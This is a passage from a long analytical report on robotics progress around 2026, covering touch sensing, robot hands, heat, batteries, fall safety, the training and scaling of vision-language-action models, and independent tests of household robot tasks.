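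His evidence that touch is essential comes from physiology. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Scientists have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. One kind of nerve ending, the Meissner corpuscle, detects the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Other sensors, in muscles and tendons, measure stretch and tension.

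Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles several attempts and takes four times as long.

The films show how much touch speeds people up, but the woman in them still lit the match with numb fingertips. One reader of the essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is well below what factory work or nursing requires. His answer is fair if robots have to match people's speed and range, but it gives less support to his stronger claim, made to another reader, that robots won't learn to do the tasks with current methods, even slowly.

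Language models are also an awkward precedent for him. He says everyone expected a machine to need some experience of the world to use language well, and that this expectation turned out to be wrong.

### What cameras can do without touch

In the same essay, Brooks cited fifteen household tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had chosen as examples of what robots couldn't yet do. Within months, robots from the American company Physical Intelligence had done most of them, including inserting a key, which Holson had expected to require force sensing. The robots used cameras and no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision alone.

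The explanation seems to be that a wrist camera can measure force indirectly. Rubber fingertips bend when they press on something, and so do many objects, so a network can learn how much force goes with how much bending. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera records the knife flexing and the bread giving way. In the glass example, losing one newton of grip moves the fingertip rubber by half a millimetre, which a camera a few centimetres away could plausibly detect.

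This is strong evidence that video contains some information about force, but it doesn't show that cameras are enough for human-level work. The method requires a clear view of something that bends visibly, and Holson had no answer for how a robot would find keys in a pocket. The robots were also several times slower than people and often failed, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't believe useful autonomous humanoids can rely on position control alone.

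### Better hands and touch sensors

A good robot hand has to be strong, light, gentle and durable, and these requirements conflict. Small motors need gears to produce enough force. A gear ratio of 100 multiplies the motor's torque (its turning force) by 100, but it also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by 10,000. The finger then hits things hard, and a light touch at its tip barely registers at the motor. Kim's leg motors largely avoid this problem, and engineers can calculate their force from the current they draw, but a finger has less room for such motors than a leg does.

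Durability, one of Brooks's complaints about jointed fingers, remains a weak point. ByteDance's engineers had to allow for torque lost as the gears wore. Touch sensors have a similar problem because they sit where the hand hits things. Holson describes them as delicate, more expensive than cameras and far less advanced. However, none of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed thought that hands would require a true material breakthrough, such as artificial muscle in place of motors. Wear therefore looks like an ordinary engineering problem, though decades of work haven't solved it.

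Researchers have begun to collect the data that Brooks says is missing. Woods (2025) reports in *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal* that Agrawal, who leads a robot-learning group at MIT, considers hands the hardest problem for humanoids and calls forces "the language of manipulation". His group built DEXOP, a device in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers follow the person's, and the person feels resistance at the joints while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record what they touch. Brooks calls it a step beyond visual data. Collecting a great deal of this touch data would be expensive.

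Companies report faster progress. In *Introducing Instinct*, Lin and Sun (2026) describe robots from their company, Dexterity, that place items by touch in commercial use. The robots read their sensors 500 to 2,000 times a second and take a median of 4.55 seconds per placement. In May 2026 the start-up Genesis AI showed a robot hand cracking eggs, chopping vegetables, taping wires and solving a Rubik's cube, reportedly without human control and at normal speed (Koetsier, in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*). The company claims "human-level physical manipulation capabilities", according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026). The company's own film can show that the hand is physically capable of these tasks, which is more than earlier hands managed, but not how often it succeeds or how long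 it lasts. Google DeepMind is more cautious and says its latest robot model's skill with several fingers is uneven (ZURB's *Robots Just Got a Brain That Works Across Bodies*).

### Heat

The heat in an electric motor grows with the square of its torque, so a joint that pushes twice as hard heats up four times as fast. Crouching heats the knee motors especially quickly because they have to hold the body up continuously. Ze and colleagues found that the G1's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially in tasks that required crouching, and had to cool down between tests.

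Engineers have since found several ways around this. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), Ségas, Opra and colleagues retrained the gait of the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) also describes a heat-aware gait that kept another four-legged robot cool. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), Inami, Sato and colleagues prepared a G1 for the robot games in Beijing, where it had to run without human control.

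| Robot and task | Before | After | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 walking with 5 kg (Ségas and colleagues) | Overheated after 19 minutes | Battery empty after 174 minutes | New gait |
| Four-legged robot walking with 3 kg (*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*) | Overheated after 7 minutes | Battery empty after more than 26 minutes | New gait |
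| G1 running (Inami and colleagues) | Motors cut out after about 50 metres | Ran 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds | New gait, metal plates to carry heat away, speed limits |
| G1 carrying a light box (Understanding AI) | About 5 minutes of work, then 30 to 60 of rest | 5 to 15 minutes of work, then 10 of rest | Redesign by Unitree |

The Go2's motors take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts seconds, so the robot can't learn from its temperature which steps caused the heat. Ségas and colleagues therefore calculated the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way, and penalised gaits that made the hottest motor hotter. The robot learned to stand on straighter legs and spread the work among its joints, and it walked 10 kilometres instead of 1.1 without any new parts.

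Overheating therefore looks like an ordinary engineering problem, at least for walking. A better gait can't remove the effort of lifting a heavy box, so lifting requires larger motors or better cooling. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, but liquid cooling adds weight and cost and uses power. Even after its redesign, a G1 carrying boxes can work for only a third to three-fifths of the time. Part of this limit may be specific to Unitree, which keeps its prices low by using cheaper components.

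### Batteries

Once a robot stays cool, its battery limits how long it can work. At the loaded Go2's rate, an eight-hour shift would use about three full charges. The other four-legged robot in the table would need about eighteen. Employers can handle this with spare batteries and charging stations, which add to the cost of a robot but don't require a new discovery.

A more efficient body would help. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it on the next step, and some mechanical walkers can go down a gentle slope without any power. Most humanoids instead use strong motors to keep correcting their balance. Brooks says that decades of research on more human-like walking haven't produced a practical design. A robot also gets weaker as its battery drains, because the maximum torque its motors can produce falls with the battery's voltage. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely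 include this effect, so a controller may command more torque than the motors can produce.

### Falls

Cutting the power makes a factory arm safer, but it makes a legged robot fall over. The robot can be dangerous even while recovering its balance, because its motors have to swing a heavy leg very fast to stop the fall.

The danger increases steeply with size. If all of a robot's dimensions grow by a factor of s, its volume and mass grow by a factor of s³. Brooks therefore estimates that a robot 50% larger puts about 3.4 times as much energy into its movements, and one twice as large puts in 8 times as much. His estimate counts only the extra mass. In a simple fall, the larger body also drops from a greater height, so the energy grows as s⁴, or 16 times when size doubles.

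The G1 weighs 35 kilograms. If its centre of gravity is halfway up, a fall releases about 220 joules. A robot of the same proportions 1.75 metres tall would weigh about 85 kilograms and release about 730 joules. Small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore a poor guide to the safety of full-size ones. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size robot when it is walking.

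Falls can have causes that a short test would not reveal. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids collapsed when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching began to disconnect a cable. Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people, but plans to run them outside the enclosures, using software that slows or stops them when someone comes close. The home-robot company 1X has made its humanoid light and soft instead, but still excludes families with young children from its testing programme (Understanding AI).

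Wheels are the simplest solution, since a wheeled base stays upright when the power fails. Preventing falls is therefore already ordinary engineering in warehouses and other places with flat floors. Making a full-size legged robot safe beside people is further from solved. Understanding AI expects companies to manage it eventually but warns that faster progress in AI won't necessarily help. Brooks thinks regulators won't certify such robots to share space with people until someone develops a safer way for them to walk. That might take a new leg design rather than a scientific discovery, but until someone builds it, carrying laundry upstairs in a family home remains an unsolved problem.

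## Laboratory experiments on robot learning

The robots that did Holson's household tasks with cameras alone ran on vision-language-action models (VLAs), whose skills depend largely on their training data. Epoch AI calls robot foundation models the default method for manipulation. Experiments with these models are therefore the most direct evidence on whether known methods keep improving as developers pay for more data.

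### How developers build a VLA

A developer usually starts with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web what a mug looks like and what people do with it. The model can't yet control a robot to pick up the mug it describes. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on Google DeepMind's first robot models, describes the next steps. The developers gave the Gemini 2.0 model extra training in reasoning about physical scenes. They then trained it on a varied collection of robot actions to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA), and used smaller datasets to specialise it for dexterous tasks or a new robot body.

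The example actions used to train robots often come from teleoperation. A person guides the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second. Each recorded moment becomes a training example. The network predicts the operator's next command from the images, the joint positions and the task instruction, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error.

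A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs 3,000 for a one-minute task. VLAs therefore usually predict a short sequence of commands at once. If each sequence lasts a second, the network makes 60 decisions instead of 3,000, and the movement is smoother. But the robot may react late to anything unexpected that happens within that second.

Developers also mix in data that contain no movements. *π0.5*, a paper on a VLA from Physical Intelligence, describes training on data from several kinds of robot, web data, the locations of objects in images, and the next subtask in a longer job. A robot cleaning a kitchen can then choose a subtask, such as picking up a plate, before it works out how to move.

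Humanoids often use several networks together. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network takes input from the cameras, the fingertip sensors and the position of the body, and controls every joint. A faster layer beneath it, which Figure trained entirely in simulation in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, handles balance. Google DeepMind places a reasoning model above the vision-language-action model (VLA) to break a goal into steps and pass them down.

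After learning by imitation, a robot model can practise by reinforcement learning. The robot-software company Skild AI recently used this approach to teach a model football in a simulator. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026), the model first did dribbling and kicking drills, with human movements as a reference and a separate reward for each skill. It then played against recent versions of itself for more than 140 simulated years, with the objective of scoring goals, and learned to tackle, shield the ball and get up after falls. Skild hasn't shown that this practice improves commercial work.

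### Why imitation drifts

Ross and Bagnell's bound, by which the loss from imitation can grow as T²ε, is easy to reproduce with small numbers. Suppose a robot has a chance ε of 1 in 1,000 of making a mistake at each step. Suppose also that after a mistake it never finds its way back, so that the mistaken step and all later ones are wasted. For a task of T steps, the expected number of wasted steps is approximately

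ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

A robot that can't recover from its mistakes wastes about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. If it could recover from each mistake by losing only one step, it would waste just 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average. The robot makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to its ability to recover.

Flawless demonstrations teach a robot little about recovering from mistakes because the operator makes none. One remedy is to let the robot act while a person watches, takes over when it goes wrong and shows it how to recover. The new examples then cover positions that the robot's own mistakes lead to, and under suitable conditions the loss grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. The corrections must be good, however, because hesitant ones made Xu and colleagues' peg-inserting robot less precise.

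Practice has a similar effect without a person demonstrating each recovery. When something goes wrong, the robot tries various actions and learns which ones fix it. Generalist's *GEN-1*, about the company's April 2026 model, describes a robot that sometimes knocked a washer out of its grip while sorting car parts. It would set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries are well outside the training data.

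### The arithmetic of the data gap

Goldberg estimated a 100,000-year gap by converting data into human reading time. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. That is roughly the amount of text developers use to train a large language model.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports that the company's robot dataset was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours of data, or about 57 years' worth. At 10,000 hours a week, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure.

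Figure collects human data much faster. Its Index programme records what people do, without involving robots at the collection stage. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. That comes to 2,100 years of experience per calendar year. At that rate, Figure would reach 100,000 years of experience in about 48 years, or in about five if it collected ten times as fast.

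However, these hours aren't equivalent to Goldberg's, because he counted hours of robot teleoperation, while most of the new data record people at work. Generalist's collectors wear or hold inexpensive devices, and the company says the base models for GEN-0 and GEN-1 learned from no robot data. Human time is also a crude unit, since an hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of the video is repetitive.

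Generalist nevertheless declares that robotics is "no longer limited by data". By Goldberg's measure, its dataset is still about 1,750 times smaller than those used for language models, so the claim can be right only if robots need much less data than language models did. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, Goldberg gives a reason to expect that robots need more. He points out that language is a one-dimensional string of words, while a hand with fingers has about 20 independent directions of movement. If each could take only ten positions, the hand would have 10²⁰ possible poses. This count exaggerates the difficulty, because only a tiny fraction of those poses are useful grasps. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much data is enough.

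### More objects, places and hours

Varied demonstrations help a robot learn more than repeated ones do. Researchers who varied the number of training objects and places separately found that success with new objects and places roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of variety brought a similar proportional gain. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place helped much less. With 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, and a different object in each place, a robot succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. A small laboratory could collect these 1,600 demonstrations.

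Such a test, however, only tries a familiar skill in a new setting. A robot that has learned to pour in 32 kitchens may well be able to pour in another, but learning to pour doesn't teach it a different skill, such as wiping up a spill.

Physical Intelligence tested which kinds of data help by training versions of π0.5, each with one source removed. About 400 hours of the training data came from the wheeled robot used in the experiments. The rest came from the web, other kinds of robot, and stationary robots in many other homes.

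| Training data for π0.5 | Success in familiar cases | Instructions followed in unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 80% |
| Without earlier data from other kinds of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 33% |

Data from other homes mattered most, even though different robots had collected it. Web data made almost no difference in familiar cases but helped the robot follow unfamiliar instructions. The last column measures instruction following, which is easier than completing the task, so it overstates what the robot could finish.

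Video of people would be a much cheaper source of training data. Physical Intelligence tested it in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and software tracked their hand movements. The researchers then trained the model on equal amounts of human and robot data. In one test, the robot data showed robots tidying spice racks in many rented homes, but only the human videos showed the apartment where the robot would work.

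Three to five hours of human video per task nearly doubled success in the new settings for a model that had already trained on many robots, places and tasks. On the spice rack task, success rose from 32% to 71%. Human video did not help a model without prior robot training. If this pattern holds more widely, a laboratory with little data could conclude that human video is useless, while one with more data would find it valuable.

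Generalist found a similar threshold for the size of the network. Its models with 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued. A plateau in a small model can therefore disappear once somebody pays for a bigger one. For the larger models, the error in predicting the next action fitted a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the error after training on D recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for each set of tasks. α determines whether it is practical to reduce the error by collecting more data. Halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data if α were 0.1, but only four times as much if α were 0.5.

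Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to success, because a small error matters far more when a robot is touching an object than when it is moving through the air. Generalist therefore compared the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were testing. Models with more pretraining (general training before training on a particular task) succeeded more often, including when each had only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from models with all the pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data. Generalist doesn't report the number of attempts.

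The company also reports that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. This fits the results on places and objects, and it means that the number of hours alone is a poor measure of a dataset.

### From 64% to 99%

GEN-1 needed much less task data. Generalist trained it on about one hour of robot data for each of several tasks and compared it with GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

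| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Run shown without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% | More than 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 100 |

Generalist's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match these three tasks. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining because the two versions otherwise shared a design. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist nearly doubled the dataset but also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. More data may account for only a small part of that gain.

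Generalist doesn't say how many attempts its percentages are based on, but the long runs provide a rough check. The robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row. A robot with a true success rate of 96.6% would do that about one time in twenty, so the run alone can't establish a 99% success rate. Packing blocks 1,800 times in a row is much stronger evidence and points to a rate of at least about 99.8%, if Generalist didn't select its best run from many.

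GEN-1 also folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and an earlier Physical Intelligence model took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. It could work faster than the people who had demonstrated the task, so robots that learn by imitation aren't limited to the speed of their human demonstrators.

These are impressive results on repetitive work at a fixed station. The robot's body and the task were both new to the model before fine-tuning, but it had been trained on both by the time of the test. Generalist adds that some tasks it attempted did not reach 99%, but does not say which or how many.

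### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026 two companies reported robots that could attempt a new task after seeing it once. Language models had acquired a similar ability, called in-context learning, several years earlier. A person puts an example in the model's input, and the model follows the pattern without any change to its weights.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tests a robot on tasks after a single demonstration. The model has a 30-second memory. A person fills 3 to 12 seconds of it with a recorded demonstration, and the rest holds what the robot has just seen and felt. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, pulling a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small updates to the model's weights, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. Generalist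 gives a spread of about ten percentage points for each average but doesn't give the number of attempts per task.

Generalist hadn't trained the model to learn this way. The ability appeared during eight months of ordinary pretraining, and it extended to demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. When given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money from it, the robot combined them into one action and added the movements needed to connect them.

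The robot also improvised with other tools after five minutes of demonstrations in which people used a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. It did the same job with a banana, and with a dustpan it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in its data and found nothing very similar to this use of the dustpan. A search of descriptions could miss a relevant example, but most demonstrations of novelty are not checked as well.

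Skild's S1 attempted longer tasks, of four to eight minutes. Skild AI says it produced all its examples with one set of weights and no fine-tuning. *Skild AI S1*, a summary by the software company eesel AI, describes a comparison between two models with the same data, design and computing power. One received a video of the task and the other received written instructions. Skild increased the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. At 100,000 hours, the video model scored 96% on tasks from its training and the written-instruction model scored 89%. On tasks they had never seen, they scored 66% and 9% respectively.

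Skild's 66% score averages progress across the steps of a task and includes cases where a person helped the robot recover, according to The Rundown AI, a newsletter. The score doesn't show how often S1 could finish a whole job alone.

Skild estimates that additional training would need about 380 teleoperated demonstrations, or 50 to 100 hours of work, to match the result from one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the additional training reached 86%. Starting with a video therefore takes less work, but for now a company that needs reliable performance would still have to collect data for the job.

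The comparison between video and text supports both sides of the argument about data. Even after a hundredfold increase in data, the text version scored only 9% on new tasks, while the video version scored 66%. But the video version's advantage grew with more data, so the method also depended on scale. Part of the difference may be that a video gives more information, since it shows how to perform each step while a sentence may only name it.

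Before GEN-1.5 and S1 appeared, Goldberg had said that a breakthrough would be a robot that could repeat a task reliably after a person showed it how, such as chopping vegetables. The two systems can do an early version of this, but not reliably.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The test closest to ordinary housework came from Figure in October 2026. Figure took its humanoid, running Helix 2.5 software, to 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels among furniture and objects it had never encountered. Earlier versions of Helix had trained on data from the places where the robots would work.

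Fox reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the tasks, counting an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. An otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on human activity completed 8%. Helix 2.5 also needed half as much task-specific data as the previous version needed for a comparable behaviour.

Fox doesn't report the number of attempts or how success varied between tasks. If Figure made only one attempt in each home, the 95% confidence interval around 56% would run from about 39% to 73%. Even then, chance would probably not explain the difference from 8%. The more serious limitation is that the robot had already trained to make beds and fold towels, so the experiment shows that its skills transfer to new homes but doesn't test whether they transfer to new chores.

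Figure had already argued in *Introducing Index* that "Generalization is a Data Problem", and the results support this for places and objects. But a household robot that fails at 44% of its chores would need someone nearby, and the published results do not show how much more data would reduce failures to 5%.

### Fingers and soft objects

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a July model from Google DeepMind that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". One version can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This suggests that each new robot body may not need its own vast dataset.

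The model was much less successful with five-fingered hands. It controlled the humanoid Apollo 2, whose hands have 22 independent movements each, and tied a bag in 44% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the hand screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time, while a simple gripper on another robot managed precise insertion 89.6% of the time. The tasks differ, so these figures don't directly measure the hand's disadvantage.

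Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported that it worked 20% to 30% faster and that its success rate rose by a relative 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists results for individual tasks and mentions a 96% success rate in a Mercedes-Benz factory trial.

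| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The tongs and toolbox tasks went from near-total failure to success in one release. The clothes and sweeping tasks remain unreliable, though a rise from 0% to 40% or 60% is still large. These tasks must have improved more than is typical, because overall success at most doubled for each type of task.

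The list omits the number of attempts, which tasks used fingers and which used grippers, and whether both models had received the same task-specific training. If only the new model had practised with the tongs, the improvement would show that it can learn the task, but not that it transfers skills better. The results therefore can't show how much of the weakness with fingers seen in July has been overcome.

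Besides collecting data, Google DeepMind made better use of the real data it had, which accounted for some of the new model's improvement. It used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to turn images of real scenes into simulations, where the robot could practise thousands of variations. It also used Argon to analyse videos of failed attempts and suggest causes.

### Is more data enough?

The best evidence for scaling comes from tests that vary pretraining and hold the rest of the system fixed. Pretraining raised success in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56% at Figure, and from 19% to 64% on Generalist's three tasks. The power laws show no sign of an early limit in large models, and Generalist says it doesn't yet see where its curve levels off. GEN-1.5 also became able to learn from a single demonstration, which nobody had built into its training. If abilities keep appearing this way, researchers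 may not need a separate method for each of the 14 skills Jang counted.

The other camp can point to the text version of S1, which still scored only 9% on new tasks after 100,000 hours. In simulated tests, none of the existing models researchers tried, including some pretrained on large collections of human video, generalised effectively to unseen tasks either. Rao, of the Google DeepMind team, told The Next Web that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who don't need hundreds of demonstrations to fold an unfamiliar pair of trousers.

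Epoch AI considers transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck. It warns that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and that transfer should not be assumed unless a test shows it. It is less concerned about speed. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but a robot can partly make up for that by working 20 hours a day or while its owner is out, though it would still fall short of human level.

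Of the remaining abilities, memory may be the easiest to achieve without new ideas. GEN-1.5 has a memory of 30 seconds, while a load of laundry can take more than an hour, and a robot searching a kitchen has to remember which cupboards it has opened. But a reasoning model can keep track of the larger job, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does for tasks of several minutes, and developers have greatly lengthened the memory of language models. Extending a robot's memory to hours of video and touch would be expensive, but it doesn't obviously require new science.

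Learning on the job is further from a solution. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the next advance in AI will come from agents that keep learning from the world they operate in, instead of from more human-made data. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* presents GEN-1.5 as a step toward this idea, but it is only a partial one. A demonstration in the robot's memory doesn't change its weights, so the robot loses the lesson once the demonstration is removed. Ten weight updates can make a lesson permanent, but Generalist reports this for separate tasks. It hasn't shown one robot learning hundreds of such lessons over months without losing earlier skills.

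Robots used to transfer their training to new skills only rarely, but they now do so at a measurable rate, at least on short tasks. Nobody has yet published a curve showing how many more hours of data would raise GEN-1.5's 59% success rate or S1's 66% to the 99% that GEN-1 reached with task-specific training. It is therefore unclear whether more data will be enough or progress will slow well before robots become reliable at unfamiliar work. Robots have recently improved quickly at using fingers and handling soft objects, but they started from close to zero.

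Much of what worked in 2026 came from language modelling, including large-scale pretraining and learning from examples in context. This supports the incentive explanation for recent years, because companies got results by paying to apply known methods to robots. The support is weaker for earlier decades, because the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. A company that bought a million hours of robot data in 2010 would have had no comparable model to train on it.

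## Independent tests of what robots can do

Companies that build robots usually choose the tasks, run the tests and decide which results to publish. If an outsider sets the tasks, the company still runs the tests and decides what to publish, unless the outsider also operates the robot. Much of the independent evidence on robots comes from tests in which outsiders only set the tasks.

### Epoch AI's grades

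In early 2026, Epoch AI graded robots on 14 tasks, considering only those that work without human control. For each task, it wrote a definition, looked for the robot that did it best, and reviewed the evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. Much of that evidence came from the makers' own demonstrations, so the grades are largely Epoch AI's assessment of what companies have shown.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
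|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
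| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a few places or under narrow conditions | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, underwater inspection |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the eleven manipulation tasks. Epoch's explanation is that navigation requires less precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The exception, warehouse picking, is a simple task, and engineers can arrange the warehouse to suit the robot.

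For laundry, Epoch's definition covers items such as T-shirts, towels, trousers and sheets, and allows a robot to take up to ten times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The best reliability figure is for simpler cloth, from a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. An inside-out T-shirt took a robot about twenty times as long as a person, twice Epoch's limit.

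For furniture, the robot has to assemble something like a small IKEA dressing table, without training on that model, in no more than four times as long as a person takes. In the closest attempt Epoch found, a robot at Berkeley held wooden planks in position for a shelf while a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

The cooking task is to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had grilled meat and made omelettes, but people had cut up the ingredients first, even for the most capable robots. None had attempted the recipe-learning part of the task. Mistakes also matter more in cooking than in laundry, because a robot can refold a towel but can't undo cooking.

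These cases help explain why Epoch considers transfer the main bottleneck. A commercial laundry can use a robot that folds only towels, but a household has little use for one that opens only one lock or needs retraining whenever someone buys new pans. If a factory needs to repeat exactly the same insertion all day, conventional automation does it better.

Epoch worries less about speed because robots can work 20 hours a day, but this argument is more convincing for homes than for workplaces. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does a little under seven hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two hours. To match a person's eight-hour shift, a robot can be at most two and a half times slower.

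Later results don't change most of the grades. When Epoch wrote, no robot had shown that it could close a trash bag. Google DeepMind's humanoid has since tied one, but in only 44% of attempts. Figure's test in 30 homes is further evidence that tidying and folding skills transfer, but its 56% success rate is too low to change either grade. Cooking has the strongest case for a higher grade, "significant limits in lab". Genesis AI has shown a robot hand chopping vegetables and cracking eggs, and two companies have shown robots attempting new tasks after one demonstration, though learning an entire recipe that way would be a much larger step.

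### Holson's household challenges

Benjie Holson, a former Google X roboticist now at OpenAI, was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 because he thought people cared more about chores than robot kickboxing. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published that September, he also argued that the popular videos of robots folding laundry gave a false impression of progress, because folding needs little force at the wrist, no sense of touch, no finger control beyond opening and closing, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres.

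Holson therefore chose 15 tasks that he thought would require new abilities, and filmed himself doing them. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do a task autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as he had.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door |
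| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The table shows the results as of January 2026. IHMC Robotics had won the first door event in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics had rolled the socks. Physical Intelligence had the other ten wins, which it announced about three and a half months after Holson posted his list. Its robot also peeled an orange, but it broke the rules by using a tool. That probably explains why Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11.

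Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the work as mostly data collection. For most tasks, the company fine-tuned its latest robot foundation model on less than nine hours of data. Understanding AI reports that the sock task used 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

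Nine hours of demonstrations takes little effort to collect, so the remaining obstacle for these tasks was largely that nobody had tried to teach them to a robot. This fits the incentive explanation. But when the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that lacked its robot pretraining, the model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps. The short fine-tuning therefore depended on the expensive pretraining that came before it.

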